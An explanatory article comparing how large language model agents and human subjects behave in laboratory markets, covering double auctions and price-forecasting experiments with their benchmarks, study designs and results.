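# Do AI agents in markets behave like the human traders of laboratory experiments?

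## What did laboratory markets show about human traders, and how are AI agents tested against them?

A laboratory market is a small market that economists set up to watch people trade under known conditions. Volunteers act as buyers, sellers, bidders or forecasters, follow written rules, and earn money based on how well they do. Edward Chamberlin ran such markets with students in his Harvard classroom and reported the results in 1948. From the 1960s on, Vernon Smith and others turned the classroom exercise into a research method. Their experiments show in some detail where human traders reach the outcomes that economic theory predicts and where they fall short.

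Researchers now run the same markets with large language models (LLMs) in place of people, to test whether they behave like human traders. LLMs are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that respond to instructions with text, which can include decisions. Here, an AI agent is an LLM that has a role, a goal and market information, and that makes bids, prices, forecasts or trades by itself. Its prompt is the written instructions and information it receives.

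How AI agents behave in markets has begun to matter outside the laboratory. In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood announced that customers would soon be able to direct AI agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents, according to the technology news site The Information. That is still few compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, and some of the people who opened these accounts appear to use them mainly for research. Shopping agents are at a similarly early stage. Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents to their websites, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

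Agents have also traded with one another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a market that the AI developer held among its employees in December 2025. Its LLM, Claude, interviewed people about what they might sell or buy, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The number of deals doesn't show whether the agents traded well. That depends on how much each item was worth to its seller and to every potential buyer, which outsiders rarely know in ordinary markets.

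### How a laboratory market works

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows what the good is worth to each trader because they set those values themselves. Suppose three buyers receive cards marked $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers receive cards marked $3, $5 and $9. A buyer's card shows what the experimenter will pay them for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card shows what a unit costs to supply. If the buyer with the $10 card buys from the seller with the $3 card at $6, the buyer keeps $4 in real money and the seller keeps $3. Economists call the amounts on the cards induced values, after the theory Smith (1976) set out in *Experimental economics*.

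The method rests on the modest assumption that people prefer more money to less. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, states it as a precept: if two options differ only in how much money they bring, and choosing is costless, a person takes the one that brings more. If this holds, the card fixes what the good is worth to subjects, whether they are rich or poor, bold or cautious.

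Trading takes real subjects effort, and some enjoy the game for its own sake or care about what the others earn. Smith's remedies are to pay a small commission on each trade (5 cents in two of the experiments he describes), make the rewards large relative to the effort, and keep each subject's earnings private. He answers the complaint that such markets are unrealistic by saying that a laboratory result should hold elsewhere under similar conditions, and that critics should bring field data suggesting that it does not. An AI agent with a brokerage account trades under very different conditions from those in a market with six traders and a stack of cards, so the laboratory results may not hold for it.

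### What theory predicts

Because the experimenter knows every card, they can calculate exactly what theory predicts. In the market above, at any price between $5 and $8, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. This is the competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which supply equals demand and the gains from trade are largest. Here the gains are $10, which is the two buyers' combined values of $18 minus the two sellers' combined costs of $8.

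Allocative efficiency is the share of those possible gains that the traders realise. Suppose the $10 buyer deals with the $9 seller, and the $8 buyer with the $3 seller. All four make money, and there are as many trades as theory predicts. But the gains add up to only $6, so efficiency is 60%.

In auctions and small groups of sellers, each participant's best choice depends on what a few rivals do, so analyzing them requires another concept, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Suppose three bidders compete in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and each bidder's private value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. Bidding the full value leaves no profit, so a bidder should bid less. If both rivals bid two thirds of their values, the chance of winning with a bid of b is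 proportional to b², and the expected profit of a bidder with value v is proportional to (v − b)b². This profit is highest at b = 2v/3, so a bidder with a value of $30 bids $20. The same reasoning applies to the rivals, so nobody gains by bidding differently. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, measure bids against the general version of this rule, in which each of n bidders offers (n − 1)/n of their value.

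Where participants forecast prices, the usual benchmark is rational expectations, the assumption that forecasts are unbiased and consistent with how the market really works. For example, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, reran a human forecasting experiment with LLMs. In that market, the average forecast of six participants largely determines the price. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, apart from a little random noise, so the forecast is right. If all six forecast 80, the price in one version of the market is about 79, so the forecast is too high. A rational forecaster also takes the other forecasts into account, so when the other five forecast 80, the best forecast is about 79 rather than 60.

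### Where people do well and where they err

People do well in some of these markets. In the double auctions that Smith published in 1962, where buyers and sellers both call out offers, prices moved close to the competitive equilibrium although no trader knew anyone else's value. Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel found in 1963, in work that Smith cites, that two or three sellers of an identical good tend to compete the price down to the competitive level. In other markets, people err in the same direction across experiments. As Shah and colleagues recount, bidders offer more than the item is worth to them when the winner pays only the second-highest bid, and they overpay for items of uncertain value. Forecasters follow trends and prices swing when high forecasts raise the price, but prices settle quickly when high forecasts lower it. When buyers cannot check the quality of a service, much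 of the possible gain from trade is lost. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reproduces human results from 2011 in which efficiency ranged from 13% to 46%, depending on the rules.

This mixture of competence and regular error is usually called bounded rationality. People with bounded rationality decide by simple rules and limited calculation, so their choices depart from full optimisation in systematic ways. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic theory at the time assumed a person who knows the options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, and he looked for rules that fit the information and computing power they have.

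One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller can simply take the first offer above that price, without working out whether a better one might follow. Chess players do something similar. Simon estimated that a position in the middle of a game has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves. When he looked only for clearly winning positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations from each of the two positions he tried.

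The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that the term, which Simon introduced in 1957, now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that their LLM agents show bounded rationality, as people do, but two traders can both fit that description and still use quite different shortcuts. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove a similar cause, since Simon based his rules on the limits of human calculation and an LLM's limits may be different.

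### How researchers put an LLM in a human subject's seat

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave the LLM instructions close to those that human subjects had read in the original experiment, published in 2009. They told the LLM that each large importer "has an advisor like you", where the original text said that the advisor was a participant in the experiment. They also left out a reference to a printed table of earnings. The human instructions asked only for a forecast, but the researchers asked the LLM for 30 to 50 words of reasoning and then a number. Even this small addition matters, because asking an LLM to reason before it answers is a well-known way of changing the answer.

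Next, a computer program draws the private values, if the market has any, and writes each one into the prompt of the agent it belongs to. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) uses a double auction based on Smith's 1962 design, in which each agent learns only its own price limit.

During trading, a human subject watches a screen and remembers earlier rounds, but an LLM keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the program must resend the instructions and the state of the market each time. In the forecasting experiment, the program sent all past prices, the agent's own past forecasts and its earnings so far. As a separate setting, the researchers also let the agent see its own messages, including its reasoning, from the last one, three or five rounds. Markets of GPT-4 agents stabilized when the agents could see three or five rounds of messages,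 but not when they could see only one.

Researchers must also choose the temperature, which sets how random the model's output is. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time. At higher values the answers vary more, which helps imitate the variety in a group of people but can also add noise unrelated to judgement. Once all the agents have answered, the program extracts their decisions, applies the market's rules, calculates prices and profits, and starts the next round.

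| Study | Market | Models | What carries over between rounds | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Price forecasting, 6 agents, 50 rounds | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | All past prices and own forecasts; own messages from the last 1, 3 or 5 rounds | 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0 |
| Shah and colleagues | Several auction formats, usually 3 bidders | GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-3-8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Nothing in the main tests; each auction stands alone | 0.5 (GPT-5-mini ignores the setting) |
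| Struski and colleagues | Double auction, 11 buyers and 11 sellers, 5 rounds | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All offers in the market and the agent's own actions | 1 |

A single run is weak evidence of how a model trades, because the same model can trade differently the next time. Struski and colleagues ran each of their markets ten times. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with more than 5,000 GPT-4o bidders for less than $400, far less than it would cost to pay that many people. But repeating a single-model market, one whose agents all run on the same LLM, samples that LLM again rather than bringing in new participants, as a new session with human subjects does. In the forecasting experiment, the agents' rules varied less than people's did.

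The human and AI experiments differ most in how they motivate traders. Human subjects receive their profits in cash, while LLMs are only told to pursue them. Shah and colleagues instruct every bidder to "place a bid that maximizes your expected profit", and the traders in the double auction get similar instructions. Smith had considered asking human subjects to act as if make-believe profits were real. He thought this could be informative, and harmless as long as subjects get more satisfaction from larger pretend profits. But he warned that the results are more likely to depend on the particular experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. By that standard every LLM experiment is role play, so it makes sense to check whether the findings hold when the wording changes. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, for instance, includes runs in which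 the agents have no stated objective.

### Close to theory, close to people, or good for the market?

Summaries of this research can seem to contradict each other. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites one study in which LLMs price assets in a "textbook-rational" way and another in which LLM forecasters depart from rational expectations much as people do. The two studies use different markets, and studies can also measure different things: how closely agents follow theory, how closely they resemble people, or how well the market as a whole works. A good result on one of these measures can accompany a bad result on another.

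Shah and colleagues report that in auctions where the winner pays their own bid, human bids miss the Nash equilibrium by an average of about 25% of the typical equilibrium bid. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), misses by less than 0.1%. It would suit someone who wants a bidder that follows the equilibrium strategy, but someone who wants to know how people would bid learns almost nothing from it. Agents that play poorly don't necessarily bid like people either. The small model Llama-3-8B misses by 38%, and it mostly bids too low, whereas people mostly bid too high.

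Equilibrium play can also be a poor strategy against people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare LLMs with people in strategic games, includes a guessing game in which LLMs came closer to the Nash equilibrium than the original human players. In the usual form of this game, the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds, and the equilibrium guess is zero. Ordinary people guess well above zero, so an agent that guesses zero will usually lose to them.

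Testing whether an AI agent bids like people takes more than one measurement. In one second-price auction, GPT-4o's average error was about 11%, close to the human average of about 9%. But among the bids that missed the benchmark, 92% of GPT-4o's were too low, while 80% of the human bids were too high. Old experiments often published only averages and regression results, so Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the distribution of human bids from these. They use the reconstruction to compare which auctions are harder and whether bids err high or low, and treat comparisons of error size as rough.

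Individual traders' success is a poor guide to how well the market as a whole works. If all six forecasters in the example above predict 80, the price comes out close to 79, and each earns about 98% of the top payment under the experiment's pay rule, even though the price is almost a third above the equilibrium of 60. In the double auction of Struski and colleagues, agents running on GPT-5.4 pursued profit so stubbornly, one cent at a time, that many never closed a deal, and the market realised between 36% and 67% of the possible gains in a round. Behaving like humans does not guarantee a good market either. Agents that perfectly imitated the buyers and sellers in the 2011 experiment on unverifiable quality would pass as human, but their market would waste more than half of the possible gains from trade.

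## Do AI traders find the competitive price in a double auction?

Most of the world's large financial exchanges use double auctions, in which buyers compete with each other to buy while sellers compete with each other to sell. The double auction is a natural first test for AI traders because human traders do so well in it. AI traders have done less well. In the closest copy of the classic experiment, none of three LLMs kept prices as near the equilibrium as the human traders had. Even the best of them missed about a tenth of the possible gains from trade in the last round.

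### How the auction works

In a continuous double auction, traders can make offers throughout the round. The highest open offer to buy is the standing bid, and the lowest open offer to sell is the standing ask. Suppose the standing bid is $1.00 and the standing ask is $3.00, so the spread between them is $2.00. A buyer who bids $3.00 or more gets the good at once for $3.00. A buyer who bids between $1.00 and $3.00 becomes the new standing bidder and waits for a seller to accept. Sellers face the same choice in reverse, so every trader has to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

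*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports ten experiments of this kind with students. In each round, the students raised their hands and shouted prices for five to ten minutes, ending with one or two calls for final offers. Two students who struck a deal sat out the rest of the round, and each student started the next round with the same card as before.

The first of these markets had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the sellers' costs ran from $0.75 up to $3.25. Pairing the highest value with the lowest cost, and so on down the list, shows where the gains lie:

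| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |

At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so the competitive equilibrium is six trades at $2.00. The largest possible total gain is $7.50. The total depends only on who trades, so these buyers and sellers can be paired in any way.

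How much the group loses from a missed trade depends on which traders miss it. If the buyer with the $2.25 card and the seller with the $1.75 card fail to trade, the group loses 50 cents and efficiency drops to 93%. If the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller fail to trade instead, efficiency drops to 67%. Missing the sixth trade doesn't change efficiency, but adding a seventh lowers it, because the buyer values the good at $1.75 or less and the seller's cost is $2.25 or more.

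Smith measured how far prices strayed from equilibrium with the coefficient of convergence, which is the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price (not around their own average), as a percentage of the equilibrium price. If the equilibrium price is $2.00, two trades at $1.90 and $2.10 give a coefficient of 5. In the first market, the coefficient fell from 11.8 in the first round to 3.5 in the fifth, so the typical gap between price and equilibrium shrank from about 24 cents to 7 cents. The average price rose from $1.80 to $2.03.

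He did not calculate efficiency, but some of it can be worked out from his records. In the fourth round the students made seven trades, one too many, so they realised at most $7.00 of the $7.50. In the fifth, the six buyers and six sellers who should have traded did so, and nobody else did, so efficiency was 100%.

### Do the rules or the traders do the work?

Three decades later, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that bid at random, with no goal, memory or strategy. The only restriction was that the programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. Efficiency was still close to 100%, and Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction rather than from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

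The arithmetic of the first market helps explain this. If a random buyer with a $3.25 card is equally likely to bid any amount from zero to $3.25, about 38% of its bids will be $2.00 or more. Such a buyer makes generous offers by chance and never holds out for a better deal.

Later research gives two reasons to doubt that the market's rules alone would make any LLM that avoided losses trade efficiently. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no real exchange could enforce the ban on losses, since that would require knowing what the good is worth to each trader. They argue that the ban is sensible behaviour built into the programs, and without it the random bidders do not trade efficiently. They also show that the random bidders' prices never settle. The standard deviation of prices was typically 8.53, against 1.70 in comparable rounds with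 people. A program with a simple learning rule came much closer to the human figure, at 1.74. It estimated from past offers how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected profit.

The other doubt concerns a rule in the 1993 simulations that cancelled all open offers after every trade, so traders had to bid again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, ran random bidders with and without this rule. When each trader got only one chance to make an offer, average efficiency was 91.0% with the rule and 49.7% without it.

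A double auction can deliver most of the gains from trade even with very simple traders, provided they avoid losses and can try enough prices. Stable prices also require some learning. Theorists have only recently begun to explain why prices converge among human traders. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that any outcome that repeated double auctions keep returning to is a form of competitive equilibrium. But the proof assumes that traders bid the most they are willing to pay and ask the least they are willing to accept. In practice, traders often bid less and ask for more, and LLMs can do so to an extreme degree.

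### AI traders in Smith's market

Jia and Yuan (2024) were the first to put an LLM into this market, in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*. They gave the same 22 cards to separate sessions of ChatGPT-4. The agents made five or six trades in every round, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20, but price dispersion rose and fell instead of declining steadily. Jia and Yuan concluded that LLMs, unlike people, could not reach equilibrium.

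The paper's own figures look better than that. In the last round, the AI traders' dispersion was 2.67, lower than the students' 3.5. The comparison is rough, because the paper's figures look like average deviations from $2.00, which tend to be smaller than the standard deviations Smith used. With only one set of five rounds, it is also hard to tell a failure to learn from chance.

Struski and colleagues ran the same market again in 2026 with three newer models. The table lists the results for rounds 1 to 5 in order, and the newer models' figures are averages over ten runs.

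| Traders | Trades | Price dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Smith) | 5, 5, 5, 7, 6 | 11.8, 8.1, 5.2, 5.5, 3.5 | 100% in round 5 |
| ChatGPT-4 (Jia and Yuan) | 6, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 4.2, 20.0, 11.3, 11.8, 2.7 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 5.7, 5.7, 5.8, 6.2 | 27.6, 18.2, 12.6, 13.6, 11.7 | 79%, 86%, 89%, 89%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.6, 3.9, 3.3, 4.1 | 24.7, 20.6, 25.7, 20.9, 28.1 | 83%, 70%, 66%, 58%, 72% |
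| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.8, 3.0, 2.2, 3.5 | 20.1, 22.1, 18.6, 18.8, 15.6 | 47%, 59%, 56%, 36%, 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, followed the human pattern of steady improvement. By the fifth round its prices were about as scattered as the students' prices had been in the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro began with the highest efficiency and then got worse for three rounds. The GPT-5.4 agents averaged fewer than four trades in every round.

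The two teams set up their markets differently, so the fall in the number of trades since 2024 does not show that newer models trade worse. In the earlier market, agents posted prices, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's price met a seller's. In the later one, the exchange rejected any offer that did not improve on the standing bid or ask. Agents in the earlier market also received up to three reminders in a row before trading closed, much like the final calls in the classroom. The later agents received no reminders, and their prompt said that a round would end after a maximum number of orders but did not give the number.

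### Why one-cent steps left trades unmade

In the 2026 market, the program picked one agent at random on each turn and gave it the chance to make an offer, for up to 300 turns per round. Most improved offers beat the standing one by a single cent, which let the agent take the lead while giving up almost nothing. But if the standing bid is $1.00 and the standing ask is $3.00, closing the spread for one trade takes 200 such steps, or two thirds of the round. Six trades in 300 turns leave an average of 50 turns for each.

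The GPT-5.4 agents took this furthest, mostly waiting until the spread had shrunk to almost nothing before accepting the other side's price. But they could also be far too generous. Once one side had made the opening offer, the first agent on the other side nearly always offered to trade at its own limit, where a deal would earn it nothing. It could instead have started with a more ambitious price and revised it later.

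GPT-5.4 mini did better because its buyers made larger concessions. Nearly 40% of their improved bids raised the standing bid by more than 25 cents, and on average they accepted a seller's price when the spread was still about 25 cents. The sellers ran on the same model but behaved much more like GPT-5.4. More than 90% of their improved offers were one-cent cuts, and they mostly waited for the spread to close. This difference cost the buyers money, as the average price was above $2.00 in every round and still $2.13 in the last. The two sides of the market are mirror images, so the words "buyer" and "seller" in the prompt must have been enough to make them behave differently.

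Struski and colleagues attribute the difference between working and stalled markets to traders' willingness to accept the other side's price. That explanation fits the two GPT models better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's agents accepted the other side's price when the spread was still about 50 cents, sooner than either GPT model's agents did, yet they made fewer trades than GPT-5.4 mini's. Trading across such a wide spread probably helps explain why their prices were so scattered, since a buyer who accepts early may pay far more than $2.00 and a seller may get far less.

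The researchers could read the reasoning of only one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used more words like "maximize" and "increment" before a one-cent step, and more like "secure" and "immediate" before accepting a price. This suggests that the agents first sought profit and later focused on closing the deal, although the text a model writes does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

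The experiment cannot show that more capable models make worse traders, because it compared only two sizes of one company's model and was not designed to test the effect of size. A simpler explanation is that the GPT-5.4 agents took the instruction to maximise profit too literally. The prompt gave no guidance on how to weigh a bigger profit against the chance of making no trade, and the agents acted as if that chance hardly mattered.

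More turns would probably have produced more trades. Struski and colleagues accept this, but reply that slow convergence matters because a market is inefficient until it converges. This is fair, but the researchers chose to allow 300 turns, and the 36% efficiency is partly a result of that choice. In the continuous double auction in *Artificial Institutions* (2026), each agent gets one turn per round, compared with an average of about 14 in Struski and colleagues' study. Random bidders were very sensitive to the number of turns, and LLMs may be too.

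Prices here often stayed above $2.00 even though the sellers could not talk to each other. This result also matters for research on collusion among AI sellers, such as *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025).

### What happens when traders know each other's limits

In all of these markets, agents knew only their own value or cost. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents trade better when they know more. Its double auction has three buyers, three sellers and a single round. Each agent submits one price without seeing the others, so buyers and sellers cannot narrow the gap between their prices by haggling. The auction then matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

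The researchers ran ten models through 30 such markets. In one version, agents saw only their own figures and the rankings of buyers by value and sellers by cost. In another, they saw everyone's exact values and costs. Seeing the exact figures lowered efficiency for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Efficiency fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7, and from 97% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop was smaller for GPT-5.1, from 98.9% to 91.0%, and for Claude Sonnet 5, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

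The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable match had led to a trade, efficiency would have been above 99% for every model. But some matches failed because agents held out for too good a price. Suppose a good is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $50 and the buyer might bid $70, and they trade at $60. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $70 and the buyer might bid only $50, in which case they don't trade and the possible gain of $40 is lost.

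Even with full knowledge, the buyer and seller don't know which price to settle on, because it is a Nash equilibrium for both to name the same price, whether $50, $60, $70 or any other between their limits. This range widens as the gain from trading grows. In markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, exact figures reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models.

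An individual agent still has good reason to want the information, even though it can hurt the group. In a further test with four models, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they had exact figures, and a smaller share when only the buyers had them.

Exact figures were less harmful to the number of deals when agents could reply to each other. In a separate bargaining game with one buyer and one seller, they raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3% when the two agents could exchange four messages, although the deals became much more lopsided. Exact figures also helped when good trades were hard to find. When two agents swapped goods of ten different kinds, nine of the ten models realised more of the possible gains with exact values than with rankings. In the double auction, the matching rule already finds the right partners, so the extra information was of little help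 and mainly encouraged greed.

Erdogan and colleagues did not run their auction with people, so it is unclear whether people would have done any better. The closest human evidence is *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, in which prices converged to equilibrium even when traders had complete information about values and costs and the equilibrium gave some of them far more than others. Prices were pushed away from equilibrium by market power, the ability of some traders to move the price by themselves. But people in repeated rounds can learn from a failed demand, which agents with a single bid cannot do.

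Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took part in both 2026 studies, reached 97% efficiency in the one-shot auction with rankings and between 58% and 83% in the continuous one. The markets differ in size, information and settings, so the gap has more than one possible cause, but it shows that a model's efficiency in one double auction is a poor guide to its efficiency in another. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) used a third design, a simulated local electricity market with repeated double auctions, and found that an LLM's bids led to more trade in the early rounds than random bids did.

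### How firm is the human benchmark?

Struski and colleagues compare AI traders with human traders from a single session, which Smith ran with unpaid students more than sixty years ago. Smith thought the students tried hard anyway, but payment did matter in another of his markets, where every seller had the same cost of $3.10. Unpaid sellers kept the price about 20 cents above that. When he repeated the experiment with real payments, every trade in the third round was at exactly $3.10.

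Dispersion also varied widely across his ten experiments. In the last round before he changed the cards or the rules, it ranged from 0.6, in a class of graduate students in economics, to 13.2, in a market that ran for only three rounds. GPT-5.4 mini's 11.7 falls within that range, but most of those markets had different values and costs, some of which make convergence harder, so this does not show that the model converges as well as people do. Still, "three times the human figure" compares the model with only one group of students.

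Better data on human traders come from *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020), which drew on 2,000 classroom experiments and found that double-auction results are highly reproducible and close to equilibrium. People clearly do get close to the competitive price, though exactly how fast is uncertain. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) uses data from a large repeat of the 1962 experiments, with 104 markets of different sizes and rules. Comparing the AI results with those markets would show how often human groups do as badly as GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.4.

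The evidence on AI agents is also limited. Five rounds are few for a model like GPT-5.4 mini, whose efficiency was still rising slightly at the end. Struski and colleagues also tested each model only on its default settings and with one set of instructions. The obvious change to try is telling the agents how many turns remain, or giving them a final call, as the students had.

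## Do AI forecasters chase price trends as people do?

In the markets described here, participants only forecast the price, rather than bargaining over it as traders do in a double auction. A computer then calculates what the price would be if investors or producers acted on those forecasts. In markets where high forecasts push the price up, people tend to follow trends. This can create enormous bubbles, which are sustained rises in an asset's price well above its fundamental value (what the asset is worth given its expected future payments). Some AI forecasters also follow trends. Others forecast the fundamental value round after round, but two of these models began to follow trends when researchers surrounded them with trend followers.

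### Why one market settles and another drifts

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares two almost identical markets. In the first, participants advise investors, who buy more of an asset when they expect a higher price, so high forecasts raise the price. This positive feedback is typical of shares. In the second, participants advise producers, who must decide how much to make before they know the price. High forecasts lead them to produce more, which lowers the price. Pig farming is a classic example of this negative feedback.

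The two price rules differ only in one sign:

- Positive feedback: price = 60 + 20/21 × (average forecast − 60) + noise
- Negative feedback: price = 60 − 20/21 × (average forecast − 60) + noise

The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets, and the noise is rarely more than 1 in either direction. Suppose all six participants forecast 70, which is 10 above equilibrium. The price then moves 20/21 of that distance, or about 9.5, up to about 69.5 with positive feedback and down to about 50.5 with negative feedback. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing, so each forecaster earns about 1,294 points with positive feedback and zero with negative feedback.

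The experiment, which Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues reported in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), took place in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 participants in 13 groups. In the six groups with negative feedback, prices swung widely at first but mostly settled near 60 well before the tenth round. In the seven groups with positive feedback, participants' forecasts came together faster, usually after a single round, but the price was only occasionally close to 60. In most of these groups it swung slowly around 60, and in two it seemed to hover above it. Nearly all participants in both markets earned close to the maximum.

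The price rules alone do not explain this difference. If everyone forecast the last price, the gap between the price and 60 would shrink by about 5% per round in both markets, and would take about 14 rounds to halve. With negative feedback, the price would also jump from one side of 60 to the other each round. People did much better than that with negative feedback because any forecast they all shared turned out badly wrong unless it was near 60. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, adds that participants' early disagreement helped to stabilise the price. Forecasts that are too high and too low partly cancel out in the average, so the price moves toward 60 and the forecasters follow.

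With positive feedback, the price lands close to whatever forecasters jointly expect, so they have little reason to correct a shared mistake. Following a trend also produces accurate forecasts. Suppose the price has just risen from 68 to 70, and everyone expects it to rise by another two thirds of that amount, to about 71.3. The price comes out at about 70.8, so the forecasts are off by only about 0.5. If everyone keeps using this rule, the price stays at about 70.8 for another round and then starts to fall, and the forecasts fall with it. In the negative-feedback market, a shared forecast of 71.3 would have produced a price of about 49.

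### How to tell which rule a forecaster uses

Researchers can work out a participant's rule from the forecasts they made. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use a formula that earlier research had found to fit many human participants:

forecast = a × last price + b × own last forecast + (1 − a − b) × 60 + c × (last price − the price before it)

They use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights a, b and c that best fit each forecaster's forecasts. The weight c measures how strongly the forecaster follows trends. The table shows what five rules would predict if the last price was 70, the price before it was 66, and the forecaster's own last forecast was 68.

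| Rule | a | b | c | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist: always expect 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Naive: expect the last price | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Obstinate: repeat the last forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 68 |
| Adaptive: go halfway between the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 69 |
| Trend-following, starting from the last price | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 72.7 |

The average human value of c was 0.67 with positive feedback and about zero with negative feedback. Every human participant in the positive-feedback markets seems to have followed trends. Some started from the last price, as in the bottom row, and others from a mix of the last price and their own last forecast.

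People can also change their rule. In the heuristic switching model that Hommes describes, forecasters choose between four simple rules and tend to move to whichever has recently predicted best. One rule is adaptive, one follows trends weakly, one follows them strongly, and one extrapolates from a reference point that changes over time. With negative feedback, trend followers make large errors, so forecasters move to the adaptive rule and the price settles. With positive feedback, trend followers' forecasts nearly come true, so more forecasters follow trends and the swings continue. Forecasters who each choose sensibly, given what has worked so far, can therefore together keep the price away from 60 for a long time. Simulated prices from this model closely match those in the human experiments. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (2013) also explains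 the experiments by this kind of switching.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 copied

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran both markets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. Those models are now obsolete, but their scores show which parts of human behaviour were easy to reproduce and which were not.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both followed price trends with positive feedback and mostly ignored them with negative feedback, as people do. The prompt told the agents which kind of market they were in. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly. With negative feedback, people reached equilibrium in about 10 rounds, GPT-4 in 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large price swings that were slower than those in the human markets, while GPT-4's price quickly settled slightly above 60, as it had in one of the human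 groups.

The agents resembled human forecasters less closely as individuals than as a market. With positive feedback, some people started their forecasts from the last price, but none of the agents did. With negative feedback, the agents mostly expected the last price to continue, while people used many different rules.

These comparisons use the settings that seemed to match human behaviour best, a temperature of 1 and a memory of the agent's last three messages. Memory had a larger and more consistent effect than temperature, and GPT-4's markets settled only when the agents could see more than their last message. When researchers choose the settings after seeing which ones look human, a good match is weaker evidence that the model is human-like by default.

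The agents' written reasoning also does not always match their forecasts. In one GPT-3.5 market, a long price rise stopped when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price to rise further. The fall probably began with random variation in the model's output rather than a change in the agent's expectations.

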